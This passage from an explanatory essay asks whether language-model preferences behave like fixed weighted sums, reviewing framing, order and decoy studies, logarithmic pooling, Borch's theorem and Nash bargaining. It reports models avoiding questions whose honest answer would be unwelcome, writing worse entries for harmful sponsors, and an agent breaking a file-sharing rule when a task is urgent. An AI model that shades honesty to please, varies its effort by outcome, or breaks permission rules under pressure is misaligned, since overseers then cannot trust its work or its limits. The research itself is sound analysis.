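Later work has mostly confirmed the basic finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fit with seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose, and the more capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Further training can weaken a model's preferences. *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) trained a finished model, Qwen3-14B, on made-up documents designed to change its beliefs or behaviour. Its average fitted probability of choosing the preferred item in a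 pair fell from about 83% to about 67%.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenged the finding about human lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, and its answers produced a ranking of countries. When they used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair.

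This result means that we can't treat the ten-to-one exchange rate as a guide to what GPT-4o would do when it can decline to choose. The fitted utilities may still describe its forced choices correctly. GPT-4o chose the neutral answer every time it was offered, and regularity allows an added option to make the others less likely to be chosen. A person who thinks all lives are equal might also lean towards one country for some trivial reason if they had to name one.

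Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Order effects are the most plausible explanation for the shifts after reversal, because the models ran at temperature 0, where randomness probably played little part, and reversing the answers adds no information about the issue. The conflict with Mazeika and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks, because combining both orders removes order effects.

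Khan and colleagues also had models compare cover letters for a job while playing a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. The role changed the ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. They chose roles that they thought should agree about what makes a good letter, but a manager and an applicant might reasonably want different things.

### Naming a price and comparing offers

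Some models also show something like the human reversals between choosing a bet and putting a price on it. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most this person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another.

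If both answers come from one utility function in dollars, they must agree. Suppose a model answers that a traveller would pay up to $400 for flight X and $450 for flight Y. If X costs $300 and Y costs $320, the traveller gains $100 from X and $130 from Y, so Y could cost $30 more before the two were equal. If the model then answers that Y would have to be $20 cheaper to match X, its second answer reverses the preference implied by the first.

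The two kinds of answer differed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Clear reversals were much rarer, at 2% to 12.5%. The best-fitting utilities still differed from the average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

Random variation can't explain most of this. Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times and counted a reversal only if the confidence intervals for the two estimates were on opposite sides of zero. Order effects are harder to exclude, because they presented the options in each direct comparison in only one order. Some of the disagreement could be sensible. A traveller with $500 can't pay more than that for any flight, so the highest price they would pay may understate how much they prefer the better flight. Since the test treats each flight or room as a whole, it can't show whether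 the weight on price, comfort or anything else increased.

### Adding an option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested Luce's axiom more directly. They had 12 models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and answer with a single letter. For the seven open models, they could read the letters' logits without estimating anything from repeated choices.

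Buchanan and Foster first offered the same portfolio as both A and B. An unbiased chooser would split its probability evenly, but most of the models put nearly all of it on one letter. To correct for this, they presented each menu again with the labels swapped, and took half the difference between the two logit gaps. For example, if a portfolio's merits add 2 logits and the label A adds 1, the logit for A minus the logit for B is 3 when the portfolio is labeled A and −1 when it is labeled B. Half the difference is 2, the part due to merit.

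After this correction, the models looked quite rational. Every model gave the higher probability to a portfolio that had both a higher return and a lower risk, and preference cycles were rare in most models. In the open models, a weighted sum of expected return and a measure of risk, with fixed weights, explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps.

Luce's axiom did much worse. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk, and scored the effect with the index

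2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the log of the odds between the original two. A score of 1 means that the odds didn't change, and a score of 0.5 means that they changed by a factor of three. The averages ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model.

I.e. the index is sensitive to how large a model's logits are to begin with.

This matters because the models differ greatly in scale. One extra percentage point of expected return added about 1.5 logits to an option's lead in Gemma 4 and 0.04 in the smaller Llama. If a third option raised every weight by 10%, a lead of 10 logits would grow by 1 logit, but a lead of 0.2 logits would grow by 0.02. Among the open models, Gemma 4 had the largest scale and the lowest score, while the smaller Llama had the smallest scale and the highest score.

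A low score doesn't prove that the trade-off between return and risk has changed. Buchanan and Foster found that adding an option mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio, and seldom which one it preferred. We would expect this if the third option acted more like a change in temperature than a change in the ratio of the weights. The order of the options may also lower scores, since the models most biased towards one letter tended to have the lowest scores. The models seem less likely to be making a sensible inference from the third option, because the menu already states the return and risk of the first two portfolios.

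The third portfolio was worse than both of the others, so this wasn't a test of the attraction effect. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) is closer to one. It tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text, on sorting requests into categories. Every kind of added category changed the odds between the existing ones. Adding a category similar to the main wrong answer took probability from that answer and raised the odds of the right one by about 10%, which is a similarity effect, the opposite of attraction. The effect persisted when neutral names replaced the original ones.

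The comparison with identical repeated calls makes noise an unlikely explanation. But this kind of similarity effect can occur even if no weights depend on the menu. If Jev is unsure what a customer means, two similar categories may split the probability of one interpretation, much as the red and blue buses split the traveller's bus trips. A new category can also change what an old one means, as when "lost card" covers less once "stolen card" is on the list.

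Other studies do report attraction effects. According to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), Bösch found that decoys influenced which products agents chose when shopping through a graphical interface. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a similar finding by Itzhak and colleagues in models trained to follow instructions. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), simulated travellers rarely took a new, inferior road, but adding it led more of them to choose the road that was better than it. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human choice, so a model playing a traveller may be imitating how people choose.

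The order of the options can easily outweigh such effects. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models on shopping decisions. When the products were matched, their order significantly affected the choices of 13 models, which usually favoured the second product viewed. Researchers who always list the target in the same place in a decoy experiment could mistake this order effect for a preference.

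### Changing the words

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, report a very large framing effect. They gave 82 models a voting problem in which anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B survive only if enough others choose B too. One version begins by stating that choosing A guarantees survival. The other emphasises that everyone survives if more than half choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second. The Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, whereas the DeepSeek models only went from 25% to 35%.

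A gap of 64.5 percentage points is too large to be chance, and a preference for one letter can't explain it, because the letters had the same meanings in both versions. But the wording may have changed what the models expected other voters to do. Choosing B is safe only if most people choose it, and a voter told that a majority for B will save everyone might reasonably expect the others to choose it too. If the models had been voting in the same election, B would have lost heavily in the first version and won in the second, so the most common answer would have been safe both times. A model with fixed concerns for its own survival and everyone else's could therefore give both answers. Wang and Zhang could test this by asking the models to predict the vote, or by telling them what share of the others would choose B.

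Framing can also shift probabilities substantially while changing few choices. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a classic choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 500 trials when the wording was about gains, and in 97% of 500 trials when it was about losses. Yet the loss wording raised the average probability of the gamble by 34 percentage points, from roughly 5% to 40%. Recording only the choices would have missed almost all of this effect, because the gamble's probability rarely exceeded one half.

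In an edited version of the problem, the loss wording had the opposite effect and lowered the probability of the gamble by 11 points. This is hard to explain by a general rule such as giving the best case more weight when the outcomes are losses. The famous version may have triggered something Jev had learned about that specific problem. Another task in the same study suggests that familiarity matters. Jev answered a well-known probability question correctly in all 500 trials, but answered an edited version incorrectly in all 500.

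Sometimes an apparent framing effect is a response to evidence. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models to estimate the chance that various plans would succeed, and added one encouraging or discouraging sentence to each. Estimates differed between the two versions by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But one of the added sentences described a company's founder as having ten years of experience in the industry, and another described the founder as never having worked on a startup, so an estimate that ignored this information would be worse.

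The benchmark's main test is a better test of framing. It asks separately for the probability of success, s⁺, and the probability of failure, s⁻, which should add up to 100%. The score is

skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻)

All 16 models had a significant skew, which was positive for 14 (by 4 to 17 points) and negative for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimism, but the formula simplifies to s⁺ + s⁻ − 100, which is symmetric between success and failure, so a positive score could equally mean that a model overestimates whichever outcome the question mentions. The two questions are about the same event, so the inconsistency isn't a sensible response to new information. It disappeared when the scenario stated the probability. The inconsistency is in the models' beliefs, and it could change their choices even if their values and weights stayed the same.

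### When values conflict

In the task experiments by Wang and colleagues, several values influenced models' choices in opposing directions. Models chose which of two questions to answer, and the researchers estimated how much each feature of a question changed its appeal. They used the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. A question gained 204 points if it allowed a very helpful answer, lost 120 if it carried a high risk of harm, and lost 310 if there was a high chance that the honest answer would be unwelcome.

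In this fitted model, a question that allows a very helpful but unwelcome answer scores 106 points lower than an otherwise identical question at the reference levels, so a language model would choose it about 35% of the time. Avoiding unwelcome truths therefore outweighs being helpful. The researchers randomised the order and estimated position bias separately, so that bias doesn't explain the result. But the calculation assumes that each feature always adds the same amount, so it can't show whether the weights change between settings.

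In another experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same length of output, they chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models. This could be described as a weight on brevity that rises for tedious work, but a fixed utility function over tasks fits just as well, because sorting words and inventing metaphors are different outcomes.

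Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities that predict a model's choices also affect the quality of its work. They had models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each one would fund. Entries written for an outcome the writer ranked highly beat entries written for one it ranked low only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A direct appeal for more effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so the writers had room to improve.

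The models did write worse entries when winning would fund a harmful cause. These beat entries from a competition with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed refusals. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so order effects probably don't explain the result. A fixed utility function could explain it, since good work would have a worse consequence, but the same function should also have made the models work harder for outcomes they liked. Perhaps outcomes carry a large weight when a model chooses between them and almost none when it is writing, unless they are obviously harmful. Or perhaps the harmful text triggered a learned reluctance that has little to do with the fitted utilities.

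### Designs that could separate the explanations

To distinguish a shift of weight from an order effect, researchers need to test many pairs of options in each context. Suppose A leads by d_1 on value 1 and B leads by d_2 on value 2. With a bonus α for A's label or position, and a temperature of 1, the log of the odds of choosing A over B is

α + w_1 · d_1 − w_2 · d_2

If a new wording lowers the probability of A from 73% to 27%, it might have changed α or the weights, and we can't determine which from a single pair. For the forager's sites, where d_1 is 5 and d_2 is 4, adding a bonus of −2 has the same effect as raising the safety weight from 1 to 1.5. The two changes have different effects on a pair of sites where d_1 is 9 and d_2 is 8. The probability of A again starts at 73%, but the bonus lowers it to 27% and the change of weight lowers it to 5%.

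Mistakes need their own term. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences from a range of economic tests using softmax with *lapses*, in which the agent occasionally picks an option at random:

P(a) = (1 − ε) · softmax probability of a + ε/n

where ε is the lapse rate and n is the number of options. If ε is 0.1 and there are two options, even a terrible option gets at least 5% of the choices. Without this term, a few odd answers to easy questions could make a model's weights look smaller than they are.

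None of this evidence shows whether the wording changed how much weight the model gives a value or only what the model reasonably inferred about the situation. A forager that thinks a predator is more likely also acts as if safety had more weight, even if the weight hasn't changed. As with people, researchers have to control what the wording conveys, and they can also ask the model what it believes.

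Imperatrice and colleagues mentioned the sum of two dice to Jev, then asked Jev to sentence a shoplifter to between three and nine months. Although the dice carry no information about the crime, the average sentence rose from 6.34 months when the sum was 2 to 6.81 months when it was 12. With 500 responses for each sum, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Between sums of 3 and 9, Jev's sentences rose by 0.3 months, compared with about 2.5 months in the original experiment with legal professionals.

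## Does it amount to a weighted sum?

A network that adds logits computes a weighted sum every time it chooses. But if the weights change from one situation to the next, its choices as a whole may not maximise any single weighted sum, and the agent can end up with less of everything it values than it could have had.

### What adding logits optimises

Let π_i be the policy an agent would follow if only value i counted and it chose by softmax at temperature 1. This policy gives option a a probability π_i(a) proportional to exp(v_i(a)). Adding the weighted scores of all the values and applying softmax is then the same as raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying the results:

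π*(a) = (1/Z) · Π_i π_i(a)^(w_i)

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this a *logarithmic pool*. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that any network with a final linear layer and a softmax combines the additive parts of its logits in this way.

The pool is the best compromise between the separate policies in a precise sense. The *KL divergence*

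KL(π ‖ π_i) = Σ_a π(a) · ln(π(a)/π_i(a))

measures how far a policy π is from π_i. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. If the weights sum to one, then for any policy π

Σ_i w_i · KL(π ‖ π_i) = Σ_a π(a) · [ln π(a) − Σ_i w_i · ln π_i(a)]

= Σ_a π(a) · [ln π(a) − ln π*(a) − ln Z]

= KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z

Since ln Z doesn't depend on π, the weighted sum of divergences is smallest when π = π*. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) gives the same identity for probability distributions in general.

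If the weights sum to some other number W, we can divide them all by W and set the temperature to 1/W. For any weights, softmax also maximises the average total score plus the entropy of the policy, −Σ_a π(a) · ln π(a), which is higher when the choice is more random. So within one context the network maximises a weighted sum plus a bonus for randomness.

The forager would choose site A with probability 0.993 if it considered only food, and 0.018 if it considered only safety. Pooling these two policies with equal weights gives 0.62, while picking one of them at random gives 0.51.

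Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) show in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* that the lottery also minimises a weighted sum of KL divergences, but with the two policies in each divergence swapped. They used both rules to write adverts on behalf of two companies, with the companies' bids as the weights. When the companies were an airline and a resort, the lottery's adverts mentioned both over a much wider range of bids than the other rule's did. When they were rivals, "Gamma Hotel" and "Beta Resort", the lottery sometimes advertised a "Gamma Resort" or a "Beta Hotel", neither of which existed. This is a risk when each word may come from a different company's model.

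Dütting and colleagues also connect the pool to training. Suppose developers train several copies of a language model on different rewards, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original. If training finds the best policy in each case, pooling the finished models gives the same policy as training one model on the weighted average of the rewards.

The pool strongly favours options on which the separate policies agree. Suppose food alone would send the forager to site M 60% of the time, to A nearly 40% and to B only 0.01%, while safety alone would do the same with A and B swapped. With equal weights, the pool chooses M 98% of the time, whereas a lottery would choose it 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues count a part of a network as better off under the pool if the pool's choices have a higher average log-probability under that part's policy than the part's own choices do. Both values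 gain in this example. They prove that all parts can gain only when there are at least three options, and that a lottery can never make them all gain.

A policy can also veto an option by giving it a probability of exactly zero, because the product is then zero whatever probabilities the other policies give it. Finite scores never produce a veto. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) uses the same rule to merge the beliefs of several agents searching for a target, and calls this veto property "zero-forcing".

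### Why efficient choices maximise a weighted sum

A choice is *Pareto efficient* if no available alternative serves one value better without serving another worse. An agent with several values would presumably want its choices to be efficient, whatever the relative importance of those values.

We can plot every policy as a point, with its average food score on one axis and its average safety score on the other. If the agent can toss coins to decide between options, the achievable points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them also lies in the set. The points that beat an efficient point on both values form another convex set, and none of them is achievable. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap, and here it has to pass through the efficient point. All the achievable points are on one side of this line, so the efficient point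 has the highest weighted sum for some pair of weights, which the slope of the line determines. Neither weight can be negative, because the set of better points extends without limit toward higher food and safety scores.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that when a machine acts on behalf of two people, any policy that can't be improved for one without making the other worse off maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities. The converse holds if both weights are positive, because any alternative that was better for one person and no worse for the other would have a higher total.

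Without coin tosses, the result can fail. Site D, with food 5 and safety 5, has more safety than A and more food than B, so neither is better than D on both values. Yet D never has the highest weighted total when all three are available, because going to A 40% of the time and to B 60% of the time gives the same average food as D and an average safety of 5.4. An agent that could make only one choice might reasonably pick D as a compromise, and no weighted sum of these scores would explain that.

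### One set of weights for every situation

Most agents face many situations, so we should ask whether their choices are efficient taken together. Suppose that situation s occurs with probability p(s), and that a plan specifies an option a_s for each situation. The argument about convex sets applies to plans too, so an efficient plan maximises

Σ_i w_i · Σ_s p(s) · v_i(a_s) = Σ_s p(s) · [Σ_i w_i · v_i(a_s)]

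for some fixed weights. The part in brackets involves only one situation, so the plan must maximise it in every situation that can occur. The weights in it are the same each time.

An agent faces two equally likely situations, X and Y. In X, it can choose scores of (4, 0) or (0, 3) on its two values, and its weights are (1, 2). It chooses (0, 3) because its weighted total is 6, compared with 4 for (4, 0). In Y, the options are (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the weights are (2, 1), so it chooses (3, 0), again by 6 to 4.

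| Choice in X | Choice in Y | Average scores | Fixed weights that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (3, 0) | (3.5, 0) | w_2/w_1 below 3/4 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | w_2/w_1 between 3/4 and 4/3 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 4) | (0, 3.5) | w_2/w_1 above 4/3 |
| (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | None |

The agent averages 1.5 on each value, although it could have averaged 2 on both. Each choice is efficient by itself, so an observer who saw only one situation would find nothing wrong. The agent loses out because it gives up four points of value 1 to get three points of value 2 in X, then gives up four points of value 2 to get three points of value 1 in Y.

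An agent that chooses by softmax also does worse with changing weights. At temperature 1, it averages about 1.56 on each value, compared with about 1.87 under fixed weights of (1, 1).

Economists discovered this principle by studying insurance. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, analysed how insurance companies share risks with one another. The result now known as Borch's theorem, which Aase (2008) states in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate*, is that an efficient arrangement requires constants λ_i such that

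λ_1 · u_1′(Y_1) = λ_2 · u_2′(Y_2) = …

in every state of the world. Y_i is the amount company i ends up with, and u_i′(Y_i) is how much it would value one more dollar. The constants are the weights on the companies' utilities, and they don't depend on the state.

If the ratios did vary, both companies could gain by trading. Suppose fires and floods are equally likely. After a fire, an extra dollar gives each company 1 unit of utility. After a flood, it gives company 1 two units and company 2 one unit. Company 2 could then promise company 1 a dollar after a flood in return for $1.50 after a fire. Company 1 would gain 2 units in a flood and lose 1.5 in a fire, while company 2 would lose 1 in a flood and gain 1.5 in a fire. Our agent is missing the same kind of trade between its own two values.

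*Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance* explains that any positive fixed weights give an efficient arrangement. Choosing between them requires a principle other than efficiency, such as a fair bargain.

### When changing weights lose nothing

All of this assumes that a point of score means the same thing in both situations. Suppose instead that a point of value 2 is worth twice as much in X as in Y, and a point of value 1 is worth twice as much in Y as in X. In common units, the options are (4, 0) and (0, 6) in X, and (6, 0) and (0, 4) in Y. The agent's choices give it an average of (3, 3), while the supposedly better plan gives only (2, 2). In this case, the weights of (1, 2) in X and (2, 1) in Y only convert the scores into common units.

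So if a weight only reflects how much is at stake, the agent loses nothing by changing it. This is state-dependent utility described differently. If the forager's scores measure only the amounts of shelter and food, its weights have to change with danger and hunger for its choices to be efficient.

But if the weights shift because of the wording, an extra site that carries no information, or the time of day alone, the forager may be making the same bad trades as the agent in X and Y.

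The same test applies to ArmoRM, the reward model that computes new weights for each prompt. Giving safety more weight on a dangerous prompt makes sense if an unsafe answer would do more harm there. But if the safety rating already reflects the greater harm, raising the weight counts that harm twice.

### Values that come with different beliefs

The rule of fixed weights has an important exception. Critch describes Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance of looking green. Bob assigns the opposite probabilities. Each knows what the other believes, but neither changes their mind.

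If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. No robot with fixed weights can follow it. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot gives Alice everything when r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything when r is below 1/3, and halves the cake in between, whatever colour it sees.

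Critch proves that an efficient policy has to use each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person, and that the weights have to change as evidence comes in:

current weight on person j ∝ w_j · P_j(observations so far)

where w_j is the starting weight and P_j is the probability that person j gave to those observations, given the robot's actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the cake. The formula is the same as for Bayesian updating, except that it raises the weight on a person's interests as well as the credibility of that person's beliefs. If two people share the same beliefs, their probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, which agrees with an earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

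Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested this in a small grid world. One person wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that its moves failed 20% of the time. Each successful move therefore multiplied the first person's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes, when the first person's relative weight had risen about sixfold. When the researchers placed the agent in a world where moves could fail, its first move failed, which reduced the first person's weight to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

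The first agent followed a single efficient policy from the start, though an observer might think it had changed its mind about what mattered. Desai and colleagues found that the losing person's expected reward fell sharply once the agent gave that person's interests less weight, which might tempt that person to end the cooperation.

The same idea applies to sharing risk. In 1968, Robert Wilson asked when a group that shares risks efficiently behaves like a single individual with one utility function and one set of beliefs. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981) explain in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* that members with different beliefs share risk efficiently when Borch's condition holds after we multiply each member's marginal utility by the probability that member assigns to the state. Members who thought the actual state more likely then get higher effective weights.

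For example, suppose two people have logarithmic utility and equal starting weights. One thinks that two states are equally likely, and the other gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. In each state, they should divide the money in proportion to the probabilities they gave that state, so the first person gets two thirds in the first state and 40% in the second. Together, the pair act like one person with logarithmic utility who gives the states the average probabilities, 37.5% and 62.5%. A single utility function can therefore fit a group even when the weights inside it change.

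This doesn't work for all utilities. Wilson thought that when beliefs differ, a group acts like an individual if and only if each member's share in each state is a linear function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The exception applies to a single agent only if its values come with separate beliefs. If the forager has one estimate of the chance of a predator, there are no differing forecasts to bet on. Betting would then be harmful, because the robot's plan is efficient only when we judge each person's prospects by that person's own forecast. If both people thought red and green equally likely, each would expect only 15 from the plan, less than the 20 from half a cake. A network might contain parts that differ in their predictions as well as in the actions they favour,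 but the studies of the maze and Heist agents didn't look for this.

### Do reasons add up?

Some philosophers think fixed weights misrepresent how reasons work. A common way to test whether a factor matters morally is to compare two cases that differ only in that factor. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), Shelly Kagan objected that this method assumes a factor contributes the same amount in every case. For instance, killing someone usually seems much worse than letting them die, but the difference may disappear if you are defending yourself against that person. Factors might multiply or otherwise interact, so a factor that matters in one pair of cases may not matter in others.

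Jonathan Dancy's *holism about reasons* goes further, holding that a consideration that counts in favour of something in one context may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe the object is blue, which in our terms means the weight has become negative.

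One reply is that these examples describe evidence or means, and the weights on what ultimately matters may still be fixed. Suppose the forager cares only about energy and survival, in fixed proportions. Shelter helps it survive only when there are predators, so the weight on shelter varies with the danger, although the weight on survival doesn't. Similarly, an object's look matters only as evidence of its colour, and the drug changes what that look is evidence for.

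This is less convincing when the consideration seems to matter for its own sake. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but many people think a torturer's pleasure doesn't. A defender of fixed weights could treat innocent and cruel pleasure as separate values. That is reasonable here, but if we could divide values without limit, fixed weights would fit any set of judgments, just as dividing Maurice's outcomes could remove any cycle.

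Another reply accepts that weights change but holds that they can still follow rules. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued that holism is compatible with general moral principles, because a principle can specify when a consideration counts and when it doesn't. In the forager's formula, for example, w_i(c) can be a definite function of the context. Holism by itself therefore doesn't rule out a weighted sum, though it makes it risky to infer the weights in one context from those in another.

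### Rules that apply only in some contexts

The AI researchers Zhou, Chen and He (2026) make a similar case against fixed weights in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*. They consider a system that scores each action on qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, then adds up the scores with fixed weights. Suppose each of two actions gets the same scores in two contexts, but a rule forbids one of the actions in only one context. For example, an assistant might be equally helpful by sending a file to a colleague or to a stranger, although only the colleague has permission to see it. Each action's total is the same in both cases, so the system ranks sending the file against withholding it the same way and must get one case wrong, whatever the weights.

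The proof is correct, but the list of scores is incomplete. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum can work once the system represents whatever determines which rules apply. In the example, we could add a score of −1 for sending a file to someone without permission and give it a large fixed weight. As they say, the harder problem is deciding which features of the context the system needs to represent.

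A large weight still leaves the rule with a price. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study agents that choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. A fixed linear policy completes the task with probability

P(task) = σ(θ_T · u_T − θ_C · u_C)

where u_T and u_C are how much is at stake for the task and for the rule, θ_T and θ_C are fixed weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If θ_T is above zero, this probability approaches one as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where people never want the rule broken. A sufficiently urgent request would then persuade an assistant to share a document that it should never share. Setting θ_T to zero prevents this, but the agent then never completes the task more than half the time, even when people would nearly always want it to.

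Brennan and colleagues illustrate this with 144 situations, in which both stakes range from 0.25 to 3. People reward the task with probability σ(2(u_T − u_C)) when u_C is below 2, and never when it is 2 or more. The best fixed weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. When u_T is 3 and u_C is 2, an agent with these weights breaks the rule about 64% of the time.

They compare policies by how fast a population of copies would grow if only the copies whose actions people rewarded could reproduce. With the best fixed weights, growth per generation is 0.074 below the best possible, so the population falls about 7% further behind each generation. For a policy that learns from experience how often people reward the task in each situation, the shortfall is only 0.005 after 20,000 generations.

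This comparison overstates the case against fixed weights. The learned policy can set a separate probability for each of the 144 situations, while the linear policy has only two adjustable numbers. Brennan and colleagues also note that a single score for each action, passed through a softmax, can reproduce the learned policy exactly. The repair that Zhou and colleagues describe also works here. If we set both weights to 2 and subtract 20 whenever u_C is 2 or more, the policy matches people's rewards exactly below the threshold and breaks the rule less than once in a million choices above it.

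However, at a u_C of 2, this agent would again break the rule more often than not if u_T rose above 12. A larger penalty would raise this threshold but not remove it. To keep the rule at any stakes, the agent needs a veto. In the logarithmic pool, a veto is a policy that gives the forbidden action a probability of exactly zero. Brennan and colleagues warn that if such a prohibition is mistaken, no later experience can correct it.

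## Does it amount to a bargain?

Two people who want different things can often find a deal that leaves both better off than no deal. An agent might resolve conflicts between its values in a similar way. It can be hard to tell from a single choice whether an agent is doing this or using fixed weights, because the outcome of a good bargain usually maximises some weighted sum too. But in a bargain, the weights depend on which outcomes are possible and on what would happen without an agreement.

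### Nash's solution

The standard theory comes from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). In one of its examples, two people, Bill and Jack, can swap goods but have no money.

| Good | Owner | Worth to Bill | Worth to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
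| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

If they can't agree, each keeps what he has. This is the *disagreement point*, meaning what each party gets without an agreement. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the gains over that point:

(u_1 − d_1) · (u_2 − d_2)

where u_i is what party i gets from the deal and d_i is what party i gets without one. Here, Bill gives up the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5, so the product is 60.

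The ball is worth more to Bill than to Jack, so the total gain would be higher if Bill kept it. The gains would then be 14 and 4, which add up to 18 instead of 17, but their product is only 56.

Nash derived the product from four requirements. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets them out in modern form. The outcome must be Pareto efficient. If the parties' positions are symmetric, they must gain equally. Changing the units of one party's utility must not affect the deal. The rule must also satisfy Nash's version of IIA, so removing outcomes the parties didn't choose can't change the deal. When the parties can also agree to lotteries, only Nash's rule meets all four requirements. If one party has more bargaining power, we can drop the symmetry requirement and raise each gain to a power p_i before multiplying.

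### Weights that come from the bargain

Maximising the product is the same as maximising its logarithm, ln(u_1 − d_1) + ln(u_2 − d_2). If a small change to the deal adds Δ_i to party i's utility, the logarithm changes by about

Δ_1/(u_1 − d_1) + Δ_2/(u_2 − d_2)

At the solution, no available change makes this positive. If the possible outcomes form a convex set, the solution therefore also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with weights

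w_i = 1/(u_i − d_i)

The party that has gained less gets more weight. Bill's weight is 1/12 and Jack's is 1/5, so a point for Jack counts 2.4 times as much as a point for Bill. Giving each good to whoever has the higher weighted score for it produces Nash's deal. For example, Jack gets the ball because his 1 point for it counts as much as 2.4 of Bill's, and Bill values it at 2.

Suppose an agent has two values, and both score 0 without an agreement. The table shows what happens under two different limits on what the agent can achieve.

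| Best achievable combinations | Nash's solution | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|
| u_2 = 10 − 2u_1 | (2.5, 5) | 2:1 |
| u_2 = 10 − u_1 | (5, 5) | 1:1 |

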